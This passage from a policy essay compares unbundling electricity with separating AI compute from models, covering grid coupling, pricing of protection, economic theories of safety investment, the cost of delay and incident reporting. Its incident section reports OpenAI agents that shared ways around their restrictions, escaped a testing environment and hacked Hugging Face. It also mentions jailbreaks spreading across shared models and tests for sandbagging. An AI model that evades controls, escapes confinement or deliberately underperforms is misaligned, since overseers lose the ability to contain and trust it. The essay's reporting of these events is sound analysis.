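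Customers may also prefer to stay with the same provider. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Haranas reports that continuing drone activity weeks later forced customers to move their work to other Amazon data centers. They might have been able to move to Google or Microsoft instead, but moving within Amazon is easier because the tools and contracts stay the same. For a developer with no second provider ready, switching would probably take weeks or months. The option to switch can protect a developer from a bad supplier over the life of a contract, but it can do little during an outage of a few hours.

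This dependence gives cloud companies bargaining power and makes outages worse than they need to be, but it differs from physical coupling. When Amazon's computers fail, Google's do not have to shut down to avoid damage, and no common operator has to decide within seconds which developers to disconnect.

### Links between AI companies

The best argument that AI has coupling of its own concerns shared models and has little to do with data centers. Thousands of businesses can build products on one model, so they share its flaws. A prompt that gets around the model's safeguards may work on all of those products on the same day. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many copies fail together because they are alike, although none has damaged another. Microsoft's bug was partly a failure of this kind. The company's tests missed it because its laboratories used a different mix of traffic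 and equipment from the real network. A developer could likewise miss a dangerous flaw by testing a model on the wrong mix of requests.

A shared flaw could do harm quickly, especially where people let AI agents trade, write code or control equipment without waiting for approval. Agents from different companies might also react to one another's output and pass a mistake between firms in seconds. This would be the closest AI comes to a power grid, but the agents would be linked by software, and a company can close a connection, limit how often an agent acts, or require a person to approve large transactions. The developer can also withdraw a faulty model from all its customers at once, unless it has published the weights for anyone to download.

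Separating compute from models would not directly change how many businesses rely on the same model, but it might do so indirectly. If more developers entered the market, customers might spread across more models, and fewer of them would be exposed to the same flaws. But the new models might have much the same flaws as the old ones, because developers train on similar data and copy one another's methods. The comparison with electricity is little help in judging which is more likely.

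Theft creates a different link. Somebody who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, even after the developer has switched off the original. The model's secrecy can't be restored, whereas utilities had restored nearly all of the Northeast's power within days. The theft need not disturb the original or any other model, so it does not spread like a blackout. Of all these links, theft is the most closely tied to who owns the computers, because the weights usually sit on a compute provider's machines and both the provider and the developer help guard them. A thief who broke into a cloud used by several developers might also get more than one model.

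Competition also links AI developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic each expect the other to release a powerful model next month, both may shorten their safety tests. Like generators disconnecting from a failing grid, each company protects itself and leaves the others worse off. This may well be the most important link in AI. But it works over weeks or months, through managers' guesses about their rivals, and a manager can decide to wait, whereas a protective device disconnects a generator as soon as grid conditions reach a preset limit.

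Competition also mostly links companies in the same layer. Owning data centers does not give Google a reason to care how carefully OpenAI tests its models, and selling the data centers would not either. A generator and the power line it uses can cause each other to fail, so it could matter whether they have the same owner. The more worrying links in AI are between developers, or between one developer and all of its customers. A rule against owning both compute and models would leave most of those links in place.

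### Data centers on the power grid

The compute layer's strong physical coupling is to the electricity system. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, part of a cable pulled free from a transmission line in northern Virginia, apparently because bolts had been badly tightened. The line's protective equipment worked as intended and isolated the fault within about a twentieth of a second. It then tried several times to reconnect the line, which is normal practice because many faults clear by themselves. Each attempt caused another brief disturbance.

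Nearby data centers reacted by disconnecting from the grid and switching to their own backup power. The first group removed 2,970 megawatts of demand. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, which caused a second group to disconnect about a minute later, removing another 1,099 megawatts. PJM, the grid operator for a region that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, put the total at about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4% of demand on its system. These data centers do many kinds of computing, not only AI.

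This time customers disconnected to protect themselves, as generators had in 2003, which left the grid with too much power instead of too little. PJM ordered plants to reduce their output. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz and recovered within nine minutes, well inside the 30-minute limit. The customers reconnected within half an hour, and PJM found no significant effect on reliability. But the two earlier events of this kind in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, had each involved only about 1,500 megawatts. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centers were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early.

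AI training can also disturb a grid when no equipment has failed. Tens of thousands of chips work in step during training, and when they finish a phase together, a large data center's demand may fall by 300 megawatts within moments and then jump back. *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (Behr, 2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, has warned that such swings could start a cascade of failures. Data center operators typically do not tell grid operators when a swing is coming. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, says that its newer Blackwell systems smooth out the swings. It worked on the problem with Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies in different layers cooperated on a shared technical danger, though Microsoft owns part of OpenAI.

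Six days before the Virginia event, federal regulators ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for data centers by the end of 2026. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC and PJM sent the regulators separate proposals in November. The first standards will not specify how large a disturbance a data center must tolerate before it may disconnect, which is the rule that matters most for an event like July's. PJM expects that rule in 2027.

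Under its draft, NERC would register the owners and operators of computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at high voltage. A developer that rents its machines might neither own nor operate the site, even though its training program determines when the chips start and stop. The site's operator would then need a contract that limits how quickly the developer's power use can change, or equipment that absorbs the swings. An integrated company such as Google could settle this internally, which gives it an advantage in coordination. That advantage concerns grid reliability, and a training run that doesn't disrupt the grid could still produce a dangerous model.

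## What is sold between layers and who pays for protection

Separate owners can still protect each other if one can pay the other to do it. A developer could pay a cloud company to guard its weights more closely, much as electricity customers pay for spare power plants. But somebody has to know roughly what the protection is worth and be willing to pay for it, though not necessarily the same person. The electricity industry has crude but workable ways to value protection and get it paid for, largely because of the product it sells.

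### Pricing a power cut

Electricity is a commodity. At any given time and place, one supplier's megawatt-hour is as good as another's, so buyers don't care who made it. Power from a coal plant and power from a wind farm run a refrigerator equally well, and once both are on the grid nobody can tell them apart. Prices do vary with time and place. Borenstein and colleagues report that spot prices in Texas averaged $27.51 per megawatt-hour between 2013 and 2020 but peaked at $5,001.

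This sameness lets planners put a price on outages. They estimate the value of lost load, which is the cost to customers of each unit of electricity they wanted and did not get. Suppose a utility could install switches that spare each of its one million customers ten minutes of outage a year, and the average customer draws 1.2 kilowatts. The switches would save

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 1.2\ \text{kW} \times \tfrac{1}{6}\ \text{hour} = 200{,}000\ \text{kWh} = 200\ \text{MWh}$$

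At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, that is worth $2 million a year, or $2 per customer. If the switches last twenty years and the regulator discounts future benefits at 7% a year, they are worth buying for up to about $21 million.

If the true value were $5,000 instead of $10,000, the switches would be worth half as much. Economists find it odd that the industry usually argues over a single number, because a power cut matters far more to someone on a ventilator than to someone heating a swimming pool. Borenstein and colleagues add that the loss depends on the weather, the length of the outage and how much warning customers get, and that there is very little research on what unreliable power costs in rich countries. However, people who argue for $5,000 or $20,000 are still pricing the same thing.

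### How power companies recover the cost

Under cost-of-service regulation, an integrated utility and its state regulator agree on how much new capacity the region needs, and customers pay for it unless the utility overspends wildly or is grossly negligent. The utility therefore has little reason to skimp on protection, and may build too much. Most of the American pressure for restructuring came from states where excessive or inefficient investment had led to high electricity prices.

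Unbundling ended guaranteed cost recovery for generators, but owners of the wires still recover their costs this way. A separated distribution company could therefore charge customers for the switches just as an integrated one could.

In Texas, a generator earns money only from selling electricity and short-term standby services, so it has to recover the cost of being ready for an emergency from the high prices that emergencies bring. At $9,000 per megawatt-hour, the price on offer during the February 2021 storm, a 100-megawatt plant that runs for ten hours earns $9 million. An owner who expects a few such hours can work out how much readiness is worth. The other American grid operators also run or require capacity schemes, which pay a generator for promising to be available, whether or not anyone needs its power. This income is steadier, but many of these schemes do little to ensure that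 the plant runs when called.

Neither method makes every company pay for the harm it causes. Some electricity retailers promise customers a fixed price without buying the power in advance. They keep the profit if wholesale prices stay low, but go bankrupt and leave the losses to others if prices soar. Bankruptcy limits what a company's owners can lose, so it also limits what they will pay to avoid a disaster. An AI developer's shareholders are protected in the same way if the developer causes more harm than the company is worth.

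### Chip time and models

In AI, rented chip time is the closest thing to electricity. An hour on a particular kind of chip does the same calculations whoever owns the building. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct among research, model development, customers and internal use. A customer can also estimate the cost of an interruption. The loss from a missed day of training is about a day's rent, plus any harm the delay does to the business. A provider can therefore promise a certain level of availability in the contract and refund money if it falls short.

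Chip time is less uniform than electricity, however. A megawatt-hour from a forty-year-old power plant is as good as one from a new plant. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft study of data center economics, estimates that producing text on three-year-old Nvidia H100 chips costs about five times as much as on the newer GB200. Anthropic's prospectus also warns that the company could end up leasing equipment that doesn't suit its needs.

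Availability is also easier to buy than secrecy. A developer most needs its cloud provider to keep the weights secret, but secrecy has no natural unit. A provider that spends another $50 million on guards and security software doesn't deliver any more chip-hours. The developer can write security requirements into the contract, such as who may enter the building and how the machines encrypt data, and pay extra for them. But it can't easily tell how much security it got, because a year without a theft may be the result of good protection or good luck. If thieves copied the weights, the contract might compensate the developer for lost sales, but it wouldn't help people later harmed with the stolen model.

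Models are much further from being a commodity. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, which is a little like charging for electricity by the unit. But Claude and Gemini write different text in response to the same request, and one may refuse a request that the other answers.

*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, by contrast, argues that developing models is becoming a commodity business, because models' abilities are levelling off and models with freely downloadable weights are catching up with the best private ones. If so, customers might soon buy from whichever developer is cheapest.

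The prediction was half right, since abilities kept rising quickly in 2026 but the leading developers have stayed close together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. A business that doesn't need the best model can therefore choose from several, and some businesses use more than one. The coding tool Cursor, for example, combines models from several developers.

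However, a business may find it harder to switch between equally good models once it has built a product on one of them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse a company that adapts a developer's model for its own users. They assume, without measuring it, that the company learns where the model fails and how best to instruct it, and that some of this knowledge is useless with any other model. They find that the developer has more trouble keeping its customer if the knowledge carries over to rival models. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* also predicts that switching will be expensive, because companies write their instructions and tests around one model.

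Even if customers could swap models freely, safety would still be hard to price. Two models might write equally good code but differ in how readily they help someone make a weapon. Since customers can't easily see how carefully a developer tested its model, most programmers would buy the cheaper one, and the more careful developer would struggle to recover the cost of its tests.

Protection is easy to price in electricity because every undelivered megawatt-hour causes customers a loss. But an AI safety failure happens while the model is working, and nobody can calculate the harm from the number of tokens sold.

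A regulator could try to price the harm directly. Suppose extra testing halves the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The testing is then worth $50 million a year. The calculation is no harder than the one for the switches, but a utility can estimate how many minutes a switch saves from thousands of past outages, and nobody has comparable records of AI disasters. Halving a 1 in 100 chance would be worth $500 million a year, while halving a 1 in 100,000 chance would be worth $500,000. Even if the regulator settled on a number, it would have no equivalent of the electricity tariff through which to charge customers for the tests.

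### Economic theories of safety spending

Economists and computer scientists have begun to study how much safety AI companies would pay for on their own. Most of this work is about the boundary between a model developer and the businesses that build products on its model. That boundary is one step further along the supply chain than the one between compute and models.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine, and the developer bears none of the loss. The developer first decides how much to spend on making the model safe. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the developer, decides how much safety training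 to add, and finally decides how much to sell.

Apart from the developer's fee, an agency's cost per unit of sales is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the developer's safety investment and $k$ is the travel agency's own, both measured in examples of training data. The exponent $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 because the developer's general examples are less useful to the agency than its own. No amount of investment reduces the cost $a$. Safety training can reduce the cost $b$, and $\beta$ determines how fast.

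Each agency wants a total amount of protection. If the developer supplies part of it, the agency cuts its own spending to match, so the total rises only when the developer alone supplies more than that amount.

The developer may spend too little on safety even to maximise the companies' combined profits. Its work makes the product safer for every agency, but it has already spent the money by the time they negotiate fees, and each agency can bargain to keep part of the benefit. A developer that captures only half of the benefit will stop investing once another dollar spent on safety produces less than two dollars of benefit. The agencies might all gain by paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately, so nobody arranges this. Competing agencies, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents can take business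 from its rivals.

Tsoy finds that shifting part of the existing liability for accidents from the agencies to the developer leaves safety investment unchanged, because the developer raises its fees to cover the cost. Adding new liability can increase safety investment, but it also reduces the profits that fund that investment. If a law made a cloud company liable for its customers' models, the company might likewise add the expected cost to the rent.

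Tsoy's theory excludes catastrophic risks and covers smaller errors that become predictably less common as companies add training data. A company can weigh the costs and benefits of reducing these errors, much as a utility does with the value of lost load. A catastrophe could cost far more than the agency and the developer could pay together, and most of the victims might be customers of neither, so fees cannot pass along this cost because no company expects to bear it.

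Safety rules can also make products less safe. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both can add safety, which increases revenue, and each company's cost rises with the square of what it adds. Suppose they share revenue equally and all other constants equal 1. Without regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, a level it already exceeds. The developer can now add nothing, knowing that the specialist must do all the work or leave the market. The specialist does the work for almost no profit, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

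Stricter rules for both companies work better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each gains from the other's extra investment, but without a rule neither could trust the other to make it.

The same numbers can be used to argue against separation. A single company that owned both stages would choose 0.5 and then 1.0 without any regulation, because it would keep all the revenue from each improvement. But it would do so only if customers pay more for a safer product. If they can't tell which product is safer, the integrated company has no more reason to invest than the separate ones do.

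Tsoy finds that minimum standards don't reduce investment, and says Laufer and colleagues get a different result because they use simplified costs and don't model competition and bargaining directly. Minimum standards may therefore backfire in fewer cases than that result suggests. Backfiring is still a reasonable worry where a cloud company and a developer both help protect a model's weights. If a law set a weak security standard for the developer alone, the cloud company might leave more of the work to the developer.

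Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, come closest to the boundary between compute and models. In their theory, developers race to build a powerful AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A disaster hurts all the developers. Performance $p$ and safety $s$ are

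$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

where $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the amounts of compute a developer spends on each, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. Safety is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute ($\beta$ has nothing to do with Tsoy's), and $\theta$ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.

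If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, those odds fall by about 29% when $\theta$ is 2 and rise by about 19% when $\theta$ is 0.5. So when the developers are alike, expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$, and more likely if it is smaller.

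Separation could raise or lower the price of compute. The price might fall if the separated clouds competed harder, but Gemini's developer might pay more than it does now because it would have to cover another company's profit margin. Jensen and colleagues use illustrative values of $\theta$ rather than measured ones, so regulators would still need to find its actual value to apply the result.

A small discount for a single developer can make a disaster more likely by intensifying the race, but a very large one can put that developer so far ahead that it no longer has to worry about its rivals and can spend heavily on safety. The partner discounts that the Federal Trade Commission found could therefore help or hurt, depending on their size. But in this theory, whoever sets the prices wants to reduce risk, whereas Amazon and Google presumably set theirs to make money. The theory also doesn't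 cover what a cloud company would do if it owned one of the developers, the situation that a separation law would end.

### Whether renting makes delay more expensive

A developer sometimes has to wait for safety reasons, and the cost of waiting depends partly on its compute contracts. In an essay published on November 30, 2026, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. No accident or security breach had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to one from September in which Amodei called for slower AI development.

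A developer that owns its computers can put them to other work while it waits, but one that rents them still has to pay the provider. Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer pays for a fixed amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. If the contract costs $10 billion a year, six weeks cost $10 billion × 42/365, or about $1.15 billion. The developer would lose the full amount if it had no other use for the machines.

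The example is not large by Anthropic's standards. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026), which is about $2.1 billion every six weeks. Its bills are growing fast. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, fall due in the year after September 30, 2026, which is about $8.1 billion every six weeks.

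A delay costs far less than these figures, because the chips have uses besides pretraining. Anthropic states in its prospectus that demand for compute has usually exceeded its supply, so it could probably use many of the idle machines to serve customers. Safety research and smaller experiments also need chips. If other work recovered three-quarters of the chips' value, the loss in the $10 billion example would fall to under $300 million. The developer is unlikely to recover the full value, because some machines might suit pretraining better than any other work.

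The terms of the contract also matter. A minimum that covers several years may let a developer use less now and more later without a penalty. Anthropic pays its three big cloud suppliers only as they deliver the capacity, as Sean notes, so a delay doesn't leave it paying for machines that haven't arrived. Its agreement with SpaceX, as first signed in May 2026, costs $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (Willison, 2026). The right to cancel wouldn't help in a six-week delay, because Anthropic would still owe rent for the 90-day notice period. In a year-long delay, it would reduce the bill from $15 billion to $3.75 billion, although Anthropic would also lose the machines.

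An owner also loses money while waiting. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, although technology companies generally spread the cost over five or six in their accounts. An owner of $30 billion of chips that last three years loses about $10 billion of value a year, or $1.15 billion in six weeks, the same as the rent in the example. With a six-year life, the accounts would show half that loss. The estimate of one to three years may be too short, since it relies partly on an anonymous engineer's account of how quickly chips wear out, but even idle chips lose value as newer ones come out.

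Owning chips helps mainly if the owner has more ways to use them than a renter does. Google could rent out chips it had set aside for Gemini, perhaps to Anthropic. A developer that rents its chips may be able to use them only for its own customers and researchers, unless its contract lets it sublet.

Delay can also hurt the public, which has to wait for better AI services. Gan examines this harm in a theory of one developer that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research, which aims at stronger models. Extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. In Gan's baseline, halving the compute for capability research slows progress by only about 29%, because progress depends on the square root of that compute. Delay does much more harm if the chips can serve customers once the research is finished, because each month of delay then keeps a large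 improvement from the public.

Gan calculates that taking the extra compute from capability research is the cheaper option if that research uses more than about 64% of the total, even when customers could later use all of the research chips. According to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. By this calculation, slowing capability research is a reasonable way to free compute for safety. But the calculation assumes a particular scenario and leaves out cloud companies, so it gives no reason to think that the answer depends on who owns the chips.

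The lost time may have hurt Anthropic more than any other effect of its delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, and Google would lose the same six weeks if it held back Gemini.

Renting probably matters more if sales fall. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to huge payments while its own customers can leave at any time. If it loses customers because a model is delayed, it still has to pay its suppliers. Google can cover a bad year for Gemini with profits from its other businesses. So fixed bills could push a developer to release a model early, even if it could keep every chip busy in the meantime. They didn't prevent Anthropic's delay, but one case can't show whether the company would have waited longer without them.

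A supplier could reduce this pressure by letting a developer suspend its payments when a model fails a safety test, in exchange for higher rent at other times. If the supplier could rent the machines to somebody else at 80% of the usual price, a six-week suspension of the $10 billion contract would cost it about $230 million. But a developer short of customers would also want to stop paying, and could pretend the reason was safety. The supplier would therefore want an independent tester to confirm the failure, just as a grid operator that pays a power plant to be available needs a way to check that it was.

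## Counting outages and detecting AI safety failures

A regulator can check most of a power company's promises by counting outages. A similar count would help show whether separating AI compute from AI models had made AI less safe, but AI disasters are so rare that several years without one would prove very little. A regulator could count reported incidents or failed tests instead, though those numbers depend heavily on what developers look for and disclose.

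### The outage indices

Utilities summarise their outages with two averages. The System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) is the number of times a year that the average customer loses power, and the System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the number of minutes that customer goes without it. If a utility has $N$ customers, and outage $i$ cuts off $N_i$ of them for $d_i$ minutes, then over a year

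$$\text{SAIFI} = \frac{\sum_i N_i}{N}, \qquad \text{SAIDI} = \frac{\sum_i N_i d_i}{N}$$

The *2025 Reliability Report* from Indiana's utility regulator (IURC, 2026) gives the same definitions in words. California's regulator counts an interruption in SAIFI only if it lasts more than five minutes (CPUC, 2026).

Suppose a town of 1,000 customers has two outages in a year. A fallen branch cuts off 200 customers for three hours, and a broken transformer cuts off 50 others for one hour. SAIFI is 250/1,000, or 0.25. SAIDI is (200 × 180 + 50 × 60)/1,000, or 39 minutes, although three-quarters of the customers never lost power.

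Borenstein and colleagues calculate that the average American customer had 1.34 interruptions and spent 5.67 hours without power each year between 2015 and 2020. Failures in local distribution accounted for 87% of that time. The other 13%, about 44 minutes a year, came from transmission failures and supply shortages.

Unbundling changed little about the local wires. If it had doubled the outages that begin in generation and transmission, the average customer would have lost power for another 44 minutes a year, less than the several hours a single bad hurricane season can add.

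*Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025), from the US Energy Information Administration, reports that the average US electricity customer had 1.5 interruptions and lost power for 11 hours in 2024. Hurricanes and other major events caused 80% of the lost hours. Without such events, the average customer loses about two hours in a typical year. In 2024, South Carolinians went without power for nearly 53 hours on average, while customers in Arizona and Massachusetts lost less than two.

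### One day in ten years

Planners can't wait for blackouts to tell them that a region has too few power plants. In North America they commonly aim for enough capacity that a shortage will force them to disconnect customers on no more than one day in ten years. They simulate thousands of possible years with different weather and different plant breakdowns, then work out the chance of a shortage on each day. If $p_d$ is the chance on day $d$, the standard requires

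$$\sum_{d=1}^{365} p_d \le 0.1$$

A region with twenty very hot days, each carrying a 0.5% chance of a shortage, would barely meet the standard if the rest of the year carried no risk. The standard counts days, so ten minutes without power in one suburb counts the same as ten hours across half a state.

A region's record of shortages can't reliably confirm that it meets the standard. A region that exactly meets it has a 37% chance of going ten years without a shortage, and a region with twice the risk still has a 14% chance. Planners trust the calculation because it is based on thousands of observations of how often each type of plant breaks down and how demand rises with the temperature. It can still be badly wrong if many plants fail for the same reason.

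### Problems with the outage figures

American utilities usually report the indices both with and without major events. Under the engineering standard IEEE 1366, a major event day is one whose SAIDI exceeds a threshold based on the utility's previous five years. In 2025 the threshold for Southern California Edison (SCE) was 2.04 minutes, equivalent to 1% of its customers losing power for about three hours and 24 minutes. SCE's *Annual Electric Reliability Report* gives a SAIDI of 545 minutes for the year, or 116 minutes without its 21 major event days.

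Leaving out major-event days is reasonable if the regulator wants to know whether routine maintenance is slipping, because the outages from one storm can hide the trend. The remaining figure can still reveal a weak grid. EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* puts the average there at 36 hours in 2025, up 19% in a year. But tree trimming and sturdier poles help most on the days the figure omits, so a regulator that paid a utility by that figure alone would give it little reason to prepare for hurricanes.

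SCE's 2025 total also rose partly because the company cut power more readily in fire weather. A fine based on total minutes would therefore have punished a safety precaution.

Utilities also differ in how they record outages. *An Examination of Temporal Trends in Electricity Reliability* (Eto, LaCommare and colleagues, 2012) covers up to ten years of figures from 155 utilities, which sold about half of US electricity. Utilities that installed or upgraded automated systems for tracking outages reported longer interruptions, apparently because their older manual methods had missed some of the lost time. Many utilities adopted these systems while restructured markets were still new, so an analyst who overlooked the change in record-keeping could wrongly blame restructuring for the longer reported interruptions.

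After allowing for this, Eto and colleagues still found that interruptions were becoming more frequent and longer, by about 2% a year. That is small compared with the usual variation from year to year, and their sample wasn't random. Larsen, LaCommare and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Changes in the Reliability of the U.S. Electric Power System*, used 13 years of data and added measures of wind, rain, lightning and temperature. They also found that interruptions were getting longer, especially when they included major events, and concluded that worse major events were the main reason. So researchers could detect a slow decline in reliability and find some evidence about its cause, but they needed a decade of records and much statistical work to do it.

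The data are much less useful for the worst blackouts. Eto and colleagues count about one major blackout a decade since the 1960s. At that rate, there would be three in thirty years on average, but chance alone would produce one or none about a fifth of the time and five or more almost as often. Even if separation had doubled the risk of a collapse like the one in 2003, we probably couldn't prove it from the number of collapses since then.

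### What a clean record proves

The same arithmetic is harsher for AI. Count one developer operating for one year as a developer-year, and let $\lambda$ be the average number of disasters per developer-year. If disasters are independent and the rate stays constant, the chance of seeing none in $n$ developer-years is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

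$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Five developers that go four years without a disaster provide 20 developer-years of data, which puts the upper limit on each developer's chance of a disaster near 15% a year. Few people think the real rate is anywhere near that high, but they believe this for reasons other than the clean record. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 developer-years without a disaster, or 600 years for the same five companies.

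A separation law would be even harder to evaluate, because the regulator would have to compare two rates. Suppose the law halved the risk of a disaster from 1 in 100 per developer-year to 1 in 200. With five developers, the chance of a disaster-free decade would rise from 61% to 78%. Such a decade would be likely either way, so supporters and opponents of the law could both keep their existing views.

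The calculation also overstates the evidence. Developers replace their models every few months, so we can infer little about the models of 2027 from a clean record in 2023. Developers also copy one another's methods, and the records of five companies that share a flaw are closer to one observation than to five.

A utility with a million customers and a SAIFI of 1.5 records 1.5 million customer interruptions in a year. These aren't independent, because one broken line can cut off a whole neighbourhood, but if the average incident affects 150 customers, the utility still has 10,000 incidents. If those incidents were independent, chance would usually move the yearly total by no more than about 2% in either direction. The real swings are larger because one storm can break hundreds of lines. Even so, the regulator will learn more about ordinary outages from a month of that utility's records than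 anyone will learn about AI disasters from decades without one.

### Incident reports

If disasters are too rare to count, a regulator can look at smaller failures that might have become disasters. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, gathers examples mostly from news stories. It helps identify what kinds of things go wrong, but it can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many similar failures went unnoticed or how much people used those models. The number of entries could rise because AI got worse, because more people used it, or because journalists became more interested.

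A developer can also know about an incident long before the public does, whereas a utility could hardly keep a blackout secret for months. In mid-June 2026, AI agents that described themselves as OpenAI's wrote about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes how outside researchers discovered the posts. The researchers believe that OpenAI had already noticed, because the agents' activity collapsed, apparently a day after OpenAI found out. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident and said it was working out when and how to share such cases. Clark is a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, but OpenAI doesn't dispute that the incident happened.

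Governments have started to require reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers have 15 days to report, and the catastrophic risks behind the law are those that would kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Cal OES also receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally.

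The definition of an incident is narrow. According to the National Law Review, it includes losing control of a model if this causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer and getting around the developer's controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a report would do little to help prevent that harm.

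The first big test of SB 53, California's AI safety law, came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other people. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state thought the hack fell below the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, had wanted a broader one, which the governor vetoed. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by late August it was asking for a stronger version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If escaped agents breaking into another company's computers don't count as an incident, the public can learn very little from a year with no reported incidents.

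The public doesn't yet know how many incidents companies have reported, because California's first anonymised summary isn't due until January 1, 2027, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) noted that the law targets only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar laws passed in New York and Illinois. New York's sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but doesn't take effect until January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights. The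 European rule is more useful here because officials hear about a theft before anyone has used the stolen model to hurt people.

All of these laws put the duty to report on the developer. When a developer rents its computers, the cloud company may be the first to notice a break-in, and the developer can then report only what the cloud company tells it. An integrated company such as Google doesn't depend on an outside supplier for this information, although it may be no more willing to tell the government. A separation law could address this problem by requiring cloud companies to report as well.

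The people who designed this approach see it as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the "evidence dilemma" governments face, in which acting too early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions but makes them disclose enough for the state to check. The report concludes that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, which seems to understate the problem after the Hugging Face case.

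Better reporting may also increase the number of recorded AI safety failures at first, as it increased recorded outages when utilities automated their records. A regulator that mistook this increase for a decline in safety would punish the developers that had started looking harder for failures.

### Tests before release

Testing avoids the shortage of data because a developer can run as many tests as it likes. Suppose a tester sends a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses all of them. By the same $3/n$ rule, the upper limit on its failure rate is one in a thousand. But an attacker can automate requests too, and if the true rate were at that limit, could expect about one success from 1,000 differently worded requests. The limit also holds only for requests like those in the test, and attackers look for ones that the testers didn't think of.

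Developers test for dangerous abilities as well as for refusals. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and Google let outside testers examine several of these. One part covers whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately did badly.

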